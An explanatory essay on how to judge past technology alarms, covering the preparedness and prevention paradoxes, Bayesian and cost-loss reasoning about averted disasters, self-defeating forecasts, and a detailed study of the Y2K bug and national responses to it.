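# True Warnings, False Alarms and Averted Disasters: The Record of Past Technology Scares

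## What makes a warning true, false or successful

New technologies have often prompted public warnings of disaster, including warnings that pesticides would poison wildlife, that power lines would cause cancer and that machines would put most workers out of a job. An alarm is a public warning that a technology or hazard will cause serious harm, whether or not the warning is right. Some alarms came true and some came to nothing, but it can be surprisingly hard to tell which were right. When no disaster follows, the alarm may have been false, or people may have acted on it and prevented the harm.

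In the late 1990s programmers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000 (the "Y2K" problem), and governments and companies paid for an enormous repair effort. Very little broke that night. Some people have since taken this as proof that the repairs worked, and others as proof that the danger was never serious.

### The parts of an alarm

A warning usually contains several claims, and each can be right or wrong on its own. Suppose an engineer tells the town below a dam that the wall has a crack. Unless the owner repairs it, the dam has an even chance of failing within five years, and the flood would kill 2,000 people. This warning includes a hazard, a condition, a probability, a date and the size of the harm. The crack could be real but the death toll ten times too high, or the death toll could be about right but the date wrong by half a century.

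In a column published a year before the Y2K deadline, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998) distinguished the question of whether a danger is real from the question of when it will arrive. She compared three old stories about warnings. Chicken Little panicked over nothing. The boy who cried wolf also raised false alarms, but there was a real wolf, and he was wrong only about where it was. Cassandra was always right, and nobody believed her. Meadows concluded from the boy's story that people who worry should watch their timing, and that people who don't should remember that a warning can fail once and still be right the next time.

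Later readers forget the condition attached to a warning more easily than the rest of it. An engineer might warn that a dam will collapse unless it is repaired. If the owner repairs it and it stands for a century, the engineer was not wrong, because the forecast was about an unrepaired dam. But someone who remembers only "the engineer said it would collapse" will count this as a failed prediction.

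Warnings that give a probability are hard to prove wrong. If an expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5% and it does not happen, the estimate may still be right, because it implied a 95% chance of no disaster. Several quiet outcomes can also be weak evidence against an estimate. If twenty dams each have an independent 5% risk of failing, the chance that all of them stand is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It takes around sixty such dams for that chance to fall below 5%. Nor would one collapse show that 5% was the correct figure. A small probability can also justify a large response. A 5% risk of losing 2,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives, so a town may have good reason to pay for a repair that will most likely turn out to have been unnecessary. Warnings that say only that a disaster "could" happen are the hardest to check, because they are compatible with every outcome.

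### Five verdicts

Once the claims are apart, each can receive its own verdict. Five verdicts cover the possibilities.

| Verdict | When it applies | What would earn it in the case of the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | The predicted harm occurred, or evidence showed it to be occurring, at roughly the stated scale | The owner does nothing, the dam fails in the fourth year and about 1,800 people die |
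| Averted | The harm would probably have occurred, but the response prevented it | Repair workers open the wall, find the crack almost all the way through, and fix it |
| Exaggerated | The hazard was real, but the warner greatly overstated its size, likelihood or speed | The dam fails, and the water floods some fields and kills nobody |
| Unfounded | Good evidence shows the hazard to be absent or negligible | Divers find that the "crack" is a stain on sound concrete |
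| Unresolved | The available evidence cannot settle the claim | The owner demolishes the dam before anyone measures the crack |

A false alarm is a warning whose main claim was exaggerated or unfounded. An averted disaster is not a false alarm, although the two look the same to a passer-by who sees only that the dam is still standing. To call a claim unfounded, investigators need positive evidence, such as the divers' report, that the hazard is absent or too small to matter. If nobody has looked, or if the studies were too weak to detect the harm, the claim remains unresolved.

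The claims within a single alarm can get different verdicts. Suppose the owner repairs the dam and the workers confirm that the crack was deep, but a survey finds that only 200 people live in the path of the water. The claim that the dam would fail counts as averted, and the claim about 2,000 deaths counts as exaggerated. If a local pamphleteer had added that the flood would poison the river for a century, and the reservoir held clean water, that claim was unfounded. Whether the alarm as a whole was right depends on which claim is treated as the main one. Critics tend to choose the pamphlet's claim, while defenders tend to choose the engineer's report.

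Meadows saw this range of claims in the alarms of her own day. She called herself "medium-worried" about Y2K and far more worried about global warming, but thought the extreme edges of both movements sounded like Chicken Little. She partly blamed the media. In her account, the media ignore a warning at first, so the people giving it try to sound more alarmed to get attention. The media then take up the story and make it more alarming still. If she was right, the public will often remember a more extreme version of a warning than the one the best-informed people gave.

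### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A prediction about what people will do, or what will happen to them, may change the outcome, because those people can hear it and act on it. The logician John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter from his nineteenth-century work on probability, contrasted such predictions with the Nautical Almanac, whose publication does not affect the planets' movements. A published forecast of human conduct gives its readers a new motive, which can make the forecast false.

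Venn's example was the biblical prophet Jonah. Nineveh was going to fall, Jonah announced it, the people repented, and God spared the city. Foreseeing the repentance would not have helped Jonah. If he had announced that the people would repent and escape, they might never have repented, and that forecast would have failed too. The difficulty comes from announcing the forecast, so even a forecaster with perfect foreknowledge would face it. Venn's solution was to make the forecast hypothetical, so that it covers both what happens if the people repent and what happens if they don't. A flat statement such as "the city will fall" is always in danger of making itself false. The engineer's "unless the owner repairs it" makes a warning hypothetical in the same way.

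The American sociologist Robert K. Merton called such predictions "suicidal prophecies". Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, wrote mainly about the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the rush makes the bank insolvent. In a footnote, he defined the suicidal prophecy as a prediction that changes people's behaviour from the course it would otherwise have taken, so that the prediction fails. He referred readers to his 1936 paper for the general statement. The more common term now is a self-defeating forecast or prophecy.

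Both of Merton's types mislead anyone who judges a forecast by the outcome alone. Merton remarked that after the bank has failed, the person who spread the rumour will cite the failure as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived without the rumour. That alarm should not count as vindicated. Conversely, a self-defeating forecast makes a warner who was right look foolish.

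A forecast is self-defeating only if the response to it changed the outcome, so a response followed by no disaster is not enough. If a preacher announces that a comet will strike a village, the villagers pray, and the comet passes by, the forecast was not self-defeating, because the prayers did not move the comet.

### The preparedness paradox

When prevention succeeds, there is no disaster to see, so the danger comes to look exaggerated and the effort unnecessary. This is known as the preparedness paradox, or, to the economist Alex Tabarrok, the prophet's paradox. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), an extract from his paper on pandemic planning, he wrote that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less they credit the prophet afterwards. Everyone blames the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, and Tabarrok asked how much credit the captain would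 have received for missing it.

Tabarrok had encountered this paradox when a critic responding to his paper cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated, since the disaster never came. Tabarrok replied that one reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to reduce ozone-depleting substances.

Tabarrok also argued that politicians gain more from dealing with emergencies than from avoiding them. Officials who stop a crisis early will seem to have overreacted, and may then find it harder to win support for measures against the next one. As evidence that planners shared this attitude, he quoted the British inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that planning had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease instead of preventing its spread. The finding fits his explanation but does not establish it, because planners might have had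 other reasons, such as a belief that nobody could stop a fast-moving virus.

British health officials had a similar worry about diphtheria decades earlier. In 1940 Britain began offering free immunisation to children across the country. According to *Vaccinating Britain* (Millward, 2019), cases fell from over 46,000 that year to 962 in 1950, and deaths from 2,480 to 49. Those totals alone cannot show how much of the fall the vaccine caused, but the officials credited the programme. They worried that parents who no longer came across diphtheria might stop immunising their children, and that the disease could return. A repaired dam stays repaired for years even if the town decides the repair was a waste, but immunisation has to continue every year, so the disease can return if people wrongly conclude that it was never a danger.

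The paradox explains why the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that a response was needless, but people who invoke it sometimes forget that it is not evidence that the response was needed. The preacher who warned of the comet could invoke it as easily as the engineer who warned of the dam, so distinguishing between their warnings requires some knowledge of comets and dams.

### Rose's prevention paradox

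Many people call the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", particularly since the COVID-19 pandemic, but that name belongs to an older and different idea. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, wrote in papers from 1981 and 1985 that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. This is because many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. In Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, for example, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, but they were so numerous that they had about half of the affected babies.

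Suppose that in a town of 100,000 adults, 5,000 have a 10% risk of a heart attack over the next ten years and the other 95,000 have a 2% risk. The high-risk group will have 500 heart attacks and the low-risk group 1,900. If a change in the local diet cuts everybody's risk by a quarter, it prevents 600 heart attacks, more than a perfect cure given only to the high-risk group could prevent. Yet a typical resident's risk falls only from 2% to 1.5%. Out of every 200 such people who change their diet, one avoids a heart attack and the other 199 have the same outcome they would have had anyway.

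Doctors call the figure of 200 the number needed to treat. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) connects it with Rose's paradox, because the more common the outcome is in a group, the fewer people need treatment for one to benefit. In the invented town the number is 40 for the high-risk group, which explains why doctors find it natural to concentrate on such patients. Rose also cautioned that measures aimed at everybody benefit each person so little that a rare side effect can wipe out the gain. He cited a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate, which seems to have killed more people than it saved.

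Even specialists find the idea hard to apply consistently. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk in praise of Rose, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway and asked why the police did not go after the boy-racers instead. The reasoning in his talk supported the fine, since many slightly fast drivers may cause more harm in total than a few reckless ones. John doubts that such reactions are merely errors of arithmetic. People have moral reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to improve the health of the whole population, and these can conflict.

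Unlike Rose's paradox, the preparedness paradox involves a mistake about the past. People draw a wrong conclusion from the absence of harm, and they would withdraw it if they could see what would have happened without the response. In Rose's paradox, the resident who says "this diet will probably do nothing for me" is correct, and would still be correct if they knew exactly what the diet prevents.

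### Errors, precaution and the missing comparison

People who respond to alarms can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting against a hazard that does not exist, as when the town pays to repair a stain. A false negative is failing to act against a hazard that does. With imperfect information, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. The town could lower its risk of a flood by repairing every suspicious mark instead of waiting for proof of danger, but it would then waste money on stains.

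Precaution means restricting something before its harm is established. The case for it is strongest where the harm builds slowly and takes a long time to reverse, because it may be too late to do much once the harm is proven. Meadows thought warnings about such harms deserved special concern and were the hardest to heed, since people have to act long before they can see any problem. The case against precaution is that restrictions have drawbacks too, including the loss of whatever good the technology would have done. Acting on a false alarm can still be a reasonable decision. If inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a mark is a deep crack, about nineteen in twenty of the repairs they order on that basis will prove needless, but the policy may still be sensible if repairs are cheap and floods are deadly.

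Whether a response prevented a disaster or was a reaction to a false alarm depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. After an owner repairs a cracked dam, for example, investigators cannot test whether it would have failed. They can only look for indirect evidence, such as how deep the crack was when workers opened the wall, or what happened to a similar dam whose owner ignored the same warning.

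## How to reason about a disaster that did not happen

After a warning and a quiet outcome, believers and sceptics can both tell a consistent story. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far the quiet outcome favours either side:

P(real | quiet) = P(quiet | real) × P(real) / P(quiet)

The left-hand side is the probability that the hazard was real, given that nothing happened. P(quiet) is the overall probability that nothing happens, counting both the case where the hazard is real and the case where it is not.

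### What a quiet outcome shows

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a suspected hazard is real. If it is real and people ignore it, the chance of disaster is 80%. A full response cuts that chance by 90%, to 8%. If the hazard is not real, this kind of disaster cannot happen.

| | People responded | People ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a quiet outcome if the hazard is real | 92% | 20% |
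| Chance of a quiet outcome if it is not | 100% | 100% |
| Belief in the hazard after a quiet outcome | 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.50) ≈ 48% | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17% |

A quiet outcome is strong evidence against a hazard where people did nothing, but almost worthless as evidence where they responded, because there it was likely whether or not the hazard was real. Anyone who wants to know whether an alarm was right should therefore look first at the places that did not prepare. If a second unprepared place also stayed quiet, the belief that the hazard was real would fall to about 4%, provided that the second place's luck was independent of the first's.

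The 48% figure assumes that the response worked. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, a quiet outcome would lower belief in the hazard to about 22%, nearly as low as if nobody had responded. Two people who disagree about the quality of the repairs can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same uneventful night.

The same numbers give the chance that the response is the reason no disaster happened. Out of 100 such cases, 40 would end in disaster if everyone ignored the warning. The response prevents 36 of those disasters, so 96 cases end without one. It was therefore the reason in 36 of the 96, or 37.5%, and in the other 60 there would have been no disaster even without a response.

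### Whether the response was worth its cost

Even a real hazard may not justify an expensive response. Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when to act, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose protection costs C, and an unprotected user loses L if bad weather comes. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection whenever p is greater than C/L.

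Few responses to a technological hazard give complete protection. If a response prevents only a share e of the loss, acting costs C plus the remaining expected loss, (1 − e)pL. That is cheaper than doing nothing when

p > C / (eL)

A repair programme that costs $100 billion and would prevent 90% of a $2 trillion loss is justified if p, the chance of disaster without the programme, is above 100 / (0.9 × 2,000), or about 5.6%. In the earlier example p was 40% (half of 80%), so the programme would easily be justified. It would also be justified at 6%, although there would then be a 94% chance that the money prevented nothing.

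Thresholds used in practice can be this low. Richardson cites C/L estimates of 0.03 for protecting drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

A response can pass the test as a whole and still include waste. Suppose the first $30 billion of the repair programme would prevent 80% of the loss, and the other $70 billion would prevent only a further 10%. The first part is worth buying if the risk is above about 1.9%, but the second is worth buying only if the risk is above 35%. Someone who thinks the risk was 10% can consistently hold that the danger was real, that the repairs were necessary and that most of the money was wasted.

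Richardson points out that the rule assumes people can put a number on every loss and care only about the long-run average. A town that one flood could bankrupt has reason to act sooner. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a damaging event occurs on one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The warning system with the lowest average loss gave false alarms on 8% of the harmless days. Limiting the worst monthly totals required a false alarm rate of 23%. But Stephenson also found that forecasts typically lose their skill as events become extremely rare, and a system then beats inaction on average only if it warns much less often than the events occur.

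### Good decisions, bad outcomes and short records

The rule uses only what people knew at the time, so the outcome doesn't determine whether a decision was good or reckless. Most people accept this in principle but have trouble applying it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8% of patients. The students' average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they had the same information about the risk both times.

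In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found a large effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count, though that estimate is less precise.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can be a clue that the decision maker ignored something outsiders could not see, which is one reason to hold an inquiry after an accident. They ruled out this possibility by telling the students everything the physician knew.

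In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy rejects comparing the largest decisions to bets. He agrees that if two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, a person who bets on black is right to do so even if a white ball comes out. But people judge a drunk driver who skids across an empty crossing differently from one who kills a child there, though only luck separates the two. Dupuy thinks humanity's technological choices resemble the driver's. He may be right about how later generations will assign blame, but a government deciding whether to pay for repairs cannot know their judgment in advance and must decide from the odds and the stakes.

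A long series of outcomes may be better evidence about a forecaster than a single one. Weather services issue forecasts every day and can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance. Warnings of technological disaster are much rarer, and as with the twenty dams, a short run without a disaster proves little. If ten independent warnings each correctly put the risk at 10%, there is still about a 35% chance that no disaster follows any of them. Suppose a sceptic puts each risk at 1% instead. Ten outcomes without a disaster fit the sceptic's estimate better, but an observer who began undecided between the two should still give the warner a 28% chance of being right. It would take 31 such outcomes in a row to push that below 5%, and a single disaster would then multiply the odds in the warner's favour by ten. A short run of warnings without a disaster is therefore only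 a modest reason to dismiss the next warning.

### Ways of estimating what would have happened

The Bayes calculation requires the probability of disaster without the response. Researchers can estimate it in several ways, all imperfect.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated comparison group | Compare places that responded with similar places that did not | The places may differ in other ways, and the response may protect the unprepared too |
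| Before-and-after trend | Extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Dose-response model | Measure how harm rises with exposure, then calculate the harm at the exposure people avoided | The result depends on assumptions about conditions nobody observed |
| Natural experiment | Find a case where an accident or an arbitrary rule decided who responded | Such cases are rare and may not be typical |
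| Test of the unrepaired system | Put the original, or a copy, under the feared conditions | A test shows that a part fails, but not how well people would have coped |

Spillover makes comparison groups especially unreliable, because precautions can also protect those who did not take them. A child without a vaccine is safer among vaccinated classmates, and a country that made no Y2K repairs could still import software that others had repaired. The response then looks useless because unprepared places seem safe, even though their safety is partly due to it. In the earlier example, if other people's precautions had halved the danger in a place that did nothing, the absence of a disaster there would lower the probability that the hazard was real to 37.5% instead of 17%.

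Trends are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. The fall in British diphtheria deaths after 1940 is much better evidence for immunisation if deaths were not already falling at a similar rate. Over longer periods, so much changes that researchers have to model it. According to UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research study of 1,729 European floods found that adaptation since 1950 had cut economic losses by 63% and deaths by 52%. Researchers could not have calculated those percentages from the raw totals alone, because population growth and climate change were increasing the risk over the same decades.

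*Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022) applies such a model to a single event, the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in 2015. Engineers there had begun strengthening school buildings in 1997, and none of the schools they had strengthened collapsed. To estimate what the strengthening achieved, the paper modelled 70 of these schools in the Kathmandu Valley. For each school, it combined the chance that an unstrengthened building would collapse under the shaking at that site with the number of people inside and an assumed death rate of 20% in a collapse. The model gave 25 deaths without the strengthening and none with it.

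A different map of the same earthquake's shaking raised the estimate of lives saved from 25 to 68. The researchers had reasons to prefer the lower figure, but the gap shows how much such estimates can vary even when the building, the hazard and the date are known. The calculation also assumed full classrooms, but the earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were almost empty. The figure of 25 is therefore an estimate of how many lives the programme would have saved on a school day. It is a fair way to judge whether the work was worthwhile, since nobody could have known the day in advance, but a poor estimate of how many lives it actually saved.

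### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

These methods treat the warning as separate from the hazard. Forecasters have a further problem when a forecast itself changes behaviour. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described.

Two papers replied in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the argument starts from the difference between a private prediction, which influences nobody, and a public one. If x is the published forecast and R(x) is the outcome that follows it, the forecast comes true when x = R(x), which mathematicians call a fixed point.

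Suppose a health office forecasts what share of a town will catch a disease. If it forecasts no cases, nobody takes care and 60% fall ill. Each extra ten percentage points in the forecast scares people into taking more care, which lowers the share who fall ill by five points. If x is the published forecast, the share who fall ill is therefore R(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. A forecast of 60% would be right if the office kept it secret, but publishing it means only 30% fall ill. If the office then publishes 30%, people relax and 45% fall ill. The public forecast that comes true is 40%, the solution to x = 0.6 − 0.5x.

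Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast always exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal of a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The line showing the outcome for each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

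An accurate public forecast may be impossible when people react suddenly to it. Suppose a dam has an 80% risk of failing, and its owner will make repairs that cut the risk to 8%, but only if the published figure is at least 50%. Then any published figure below 50% is too low, and any figure of 50% or more is too high. Jonah had the same difficulty, because he could announce only that Nineveh would fall or that it would not, and either announcement would have turned out to be wrong.

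Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it may be impractical because the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast (Palacio-Vera 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*) found that under uncertainty, even a well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses a very narrow class of data.

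Computer scientists have since taken up the problem because statistical models now make predictions that change the data the models are later trained on. For example, a traffic app that reports a clear road can fill it with drivers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that its use produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a point if, among other conditions, the model's influence is small enough. The health office could find its answer in a similar way, by publishing each outcome as the next forecast. The series 60, 30, 45, 37.5 approaches 40 because each change in the forecast changes the outcome by half as much. If people reacted so strongly that the outcome changed by more than the forecast did, the series would swing further and further from the correct answer. Hardt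 (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can also be stable when the model's influence is strong, if some part of the target, however small, does not depend on the model.

An inaccurate forecast can be more useful than an accurate one. If the health office announced that everyone would fall ill, and people believed it, only 10% would. An official who cared more about the town's health than about being right would have a reason to exaggerate.

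### Jonas, Dupuy and prophecies of doom

The German philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who warn of disasters that do not happen. In a passage quoted in Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it. He thought it would be the height of injustice to mock them later because the worst did not happen, since they may deserve credit for preventing it. His defence rested on his view that modern technology has such large consequences that people have a duty to anticipate them, even though they cannot do so reliably.

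Dupuy also thinks the main obstacle to action is disbelief, more than uncertainty. People can know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. A catastrophe that people prevent still seems impossible afterward, which would help explain the preparedness paradox.

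Dupuy, like Venn, sees no paradox in a conditional warning, such as the French traffic service Bison Futé's forecasts of how bad the roads will be if drivers do not change their plans. But he doubts that conditional warnings are vivid enough for the largest dangers, and wants people to treat the catastrophe as part of a fixed future. That future cannot be certain doom, because people who believed in it would act to prevent it. Dupuy therefore proposes announcing a future in which people avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident". The small remaining chance of an accident keeps the danger credible and people careful. He suggests that repeated near misses may have had this effect on the nuclear powers during the Cold War, although he recognises that Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, attributed the escape to luck.

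Dupuy criticises the French "collapsologists", such as Yves Cochet, who declared the collapse of globalised society certain by about 2030 and almost impossible to alter. He argues that such certainty discourages people from acting and so makes the collapse more likely, as does the complacency of optimists.

Jonas's defence can be abused, because it can make a prophecy unfalsifiable. If the disaster comes, the prophet was right, and if it does not, the prophet can say that the warning worked. Palacio-Vera sees the same difficulty for social theories in general, because the usual tests of a theory become hard to interpret when its predictions alter events.

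In the worked example, a quiet outcome after a full response left belief in the hazard at 48%, slightly lower than before. By Bayes' rule, the quiet outcome could not have raised that belief, because it is at least as likely without a hazard as with one. Jonas's argument is therefore a good reason not to mock people who gave a warning, but it is not evidence that they were right. Dupuy's accident clause does not help their case, since a small, unspecified chance of catastrophe is compatible with any single outcome. A warner who wants credit for a disaster that never came has to predict beforehand what should happen in the places that do not respond, and risk being wrong.

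## Comparing the prepared with the unprepared: the Y2K computer bug

Computers everywhere faced the Y2K deadline on the same night, and some countries had prepared for it much less than others. Few technology scares allow such a direct comparison between people who acted on a warning and people who did not. The value of the comparison depends on how little the less prepared countries had done, which is still disputed.

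### The fault and the repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s left the century out of dates because storage was expensive and they did not expect their programs to survive until 2000. This caused no trouble while every date fell in the same century. To find the age of a woman born in 1965, a program subtracted 65 from the last two digits of the current year:

In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

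The program might reject the negative age, drop the minus sign and treat her as 65, or go on calculating with the negative number. Programs that sorted records or checked expiry dates had the same fault. For example, a bank card valid until "00" seemed to have expired in 1900.

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes the main ways of repairing such programs. Field expansion, the most thorough and most expensive method, meant rewriting every date with four digits in the programs, the stored data and all connected systems. Windowing kept the two digits but added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The calculation above then becomes 2000 − 1965 = 35. Windowing was cheaper, but it worked only until dates passed the end of the window.

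The crudest repair was clock rollback, which meant setting the computer's clock to an earlier year. Setting it back 28 years kept the weekdays and leap years right, so the machine ran normally as long as nobody needed the correct year from it.

Embedded chips, the small processors built into lifts, pumps, valves and electrical switchgear, were more frightening than office software. Owners often did not know where they all were or whether they kept track of the date. One oil company had more than 40,000 on its offshore platforms. A British government campaign estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems and reported that around 5% had failed tests.

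A date fault had already disrupted an aluminium plant. Its controllers subtracted the number of days elapsed in the year from 366, which gave zero on 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year. The program accepted only positive numbers, so the whole system shut down, damaging equipment. The most extreme forecasters expected failures like this to spread from power stations to telephones, banks and water supplies. They called the result TEOTWAWKI, "the end of the world as we know it".

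### An audit before the deadline

Three weeks before the deadline, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson reported in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) what his university had found in its own systems. Its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges did work as varied as treating patients, running particle accelerators, housing students and flying survey aircraft, so they made a fair sample of small and medium-sized organisations.

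In July 1998, Anderson gave the departments a forecast. He put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, at 5%. He gave a 15% chance to lesser disruption, such as failures of local utilities, 60% to indirect disruption from business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable damage. He called the 5% only an order-of-magnitude estimate and said the forecast as a whole was fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. The quiet New Year is evidence mainly against the combined 80% chance he gave to some kind of damage.

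The departments then listed their systems and either tested them or wrote to the suppliers. Most systems were fine. The faults fell into five categories.

| Category of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Staff could reset the date by hand in January | Most of the faulty PCs |
| The users did not mind the fault | A heart recorder that put the wrong date on tapes doctors read immediately |
| Only the researchers who built the equipment would suffer | Home-made scientific instruments |
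| The system would have failed, but a software patch arrived in time | Magnetic resonance scanners |
| The system would fail and nobody could patch it, so the university replaced it | Radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms |

Anderson found that none of these bugs would have seriously disrupted the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could replace it with an ordinary one in half an hour. The most worrying fault was in the accounting software, but departments could run two copies of it for a while or go back to paper.

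Anderson wrote before the New Year, so he could not have fitted his conclusion to the outcome. He also looked at actual faults, whereas much of the later debate is based on how little went wrong at New Year. But a university can fall back on paper more easily than a bank can. The university's most expensive equipment was also safe partly because manufacturers had written patches, which they might not have done without pressure from customers everywhere.

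Anderson's reassurance did not cover large companies. In 1986 he had worked for a bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit dates. The package would have started to fail 180 days before the millennium, when it first had to handle a 180-day deposit ending in 2000, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs. But he knew companies could survive losing their computers. When an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, he saw no report that any of them had gone out of business.

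### Countries and firms that did less

Anderson had also noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He thought the two groups could not both be right. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that the New Year showed that those who did little were right.

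Quiggin's main example was Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated, months before the deadline, that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. According to Quiggin, most of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely, as did many small firms and schools in richer countries. None of them suffered much, and he concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted.

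Events in South Korea and Russia seem to support him. About 900 South Korean families lost their heating, and a court there summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. For Russia, the preliminary list of failures in Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) includes only minor glitches in the management systems of nuclear power plants.

Defenders of the repairs reply that these places were not really unprepared. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports what Y2K managers told one another at a conference in January 2000. Italy's coordinator took office in late 1998 and had no staff or budget for several months. When he asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with Italian utilities and suppliers without anyone telling the government. The control systems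 that balance loads in power and water networks also came from only six to eight manufacturers, so one manufacturer's patch could protect plants in many countries.

Quiggin objects that fixes borrowed from elsewhere should not have helped much if, as officials had insisted, every device needed its own detailed check. This is a real inconsistency in the official case, but Italy may still have been protected, because a patch for a standard product works wherever the product is in use. The objection is stronger for programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, because somebody in that country had to repair them.

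Late repairs also make it harder to compare prepared countries with unprepared ones. When a December 1999 report found most countries nearly ready, an analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited* called the sudden readiness of Italy and Spain "ridiculous". But late starters could work much faster. According to Thomas, automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few pennies.

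Italy spent a good deal on Y2K. Market researchers put its spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Americans had also spent heavily in earlier years, so even if Italy spent nothing before 1999, its total per line was about a sixth of the American one. Italy is therefore an example of limited preparation rather than none. This doesn't answer Quiggin's question of why Australia did not copy Italy and spend less. Part of the answer is that not every country could wait for another to develop the tools.

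Clock rollback was another reason so little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks. A machine that kept working because its clock was set back to 1972 is no evidence that the fault was harmless. The rollbacks do suggest that a nearly free repair was good enough for many machines, which supports Quiggin's argument about cost.

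Less reliance on computers explains Russia's experience well, but not Italy's or South Korea's. INSP's *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors* (1999), from an American nuclear safety programme, notes that the critical safety systems at Soviet-designed nuclear plants were analogue and therefore immune to the bug. The plants had also received nearly two years of American help, with some repairs finished just before the deadline. Umpleby writes that automatic controls at Russian and Ukrainian fossil-fuel power stations had date faults, and that staff ran those stations by hand.

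A power station in Kazakhstan comes closer to showing what happened where the bug was left unfixed. Ekibastuz-2 had no money to replace its faulty computers, according to Nextgov, so its staff operated it manually from 1 January.

### What broke

The Senate committee put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, and cited an estimate of $500 billion for the world. It judged the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction look too dangerous. The committee was right to judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, but it did not compare costs with benefits, and it had spent almost two years urging people to act.

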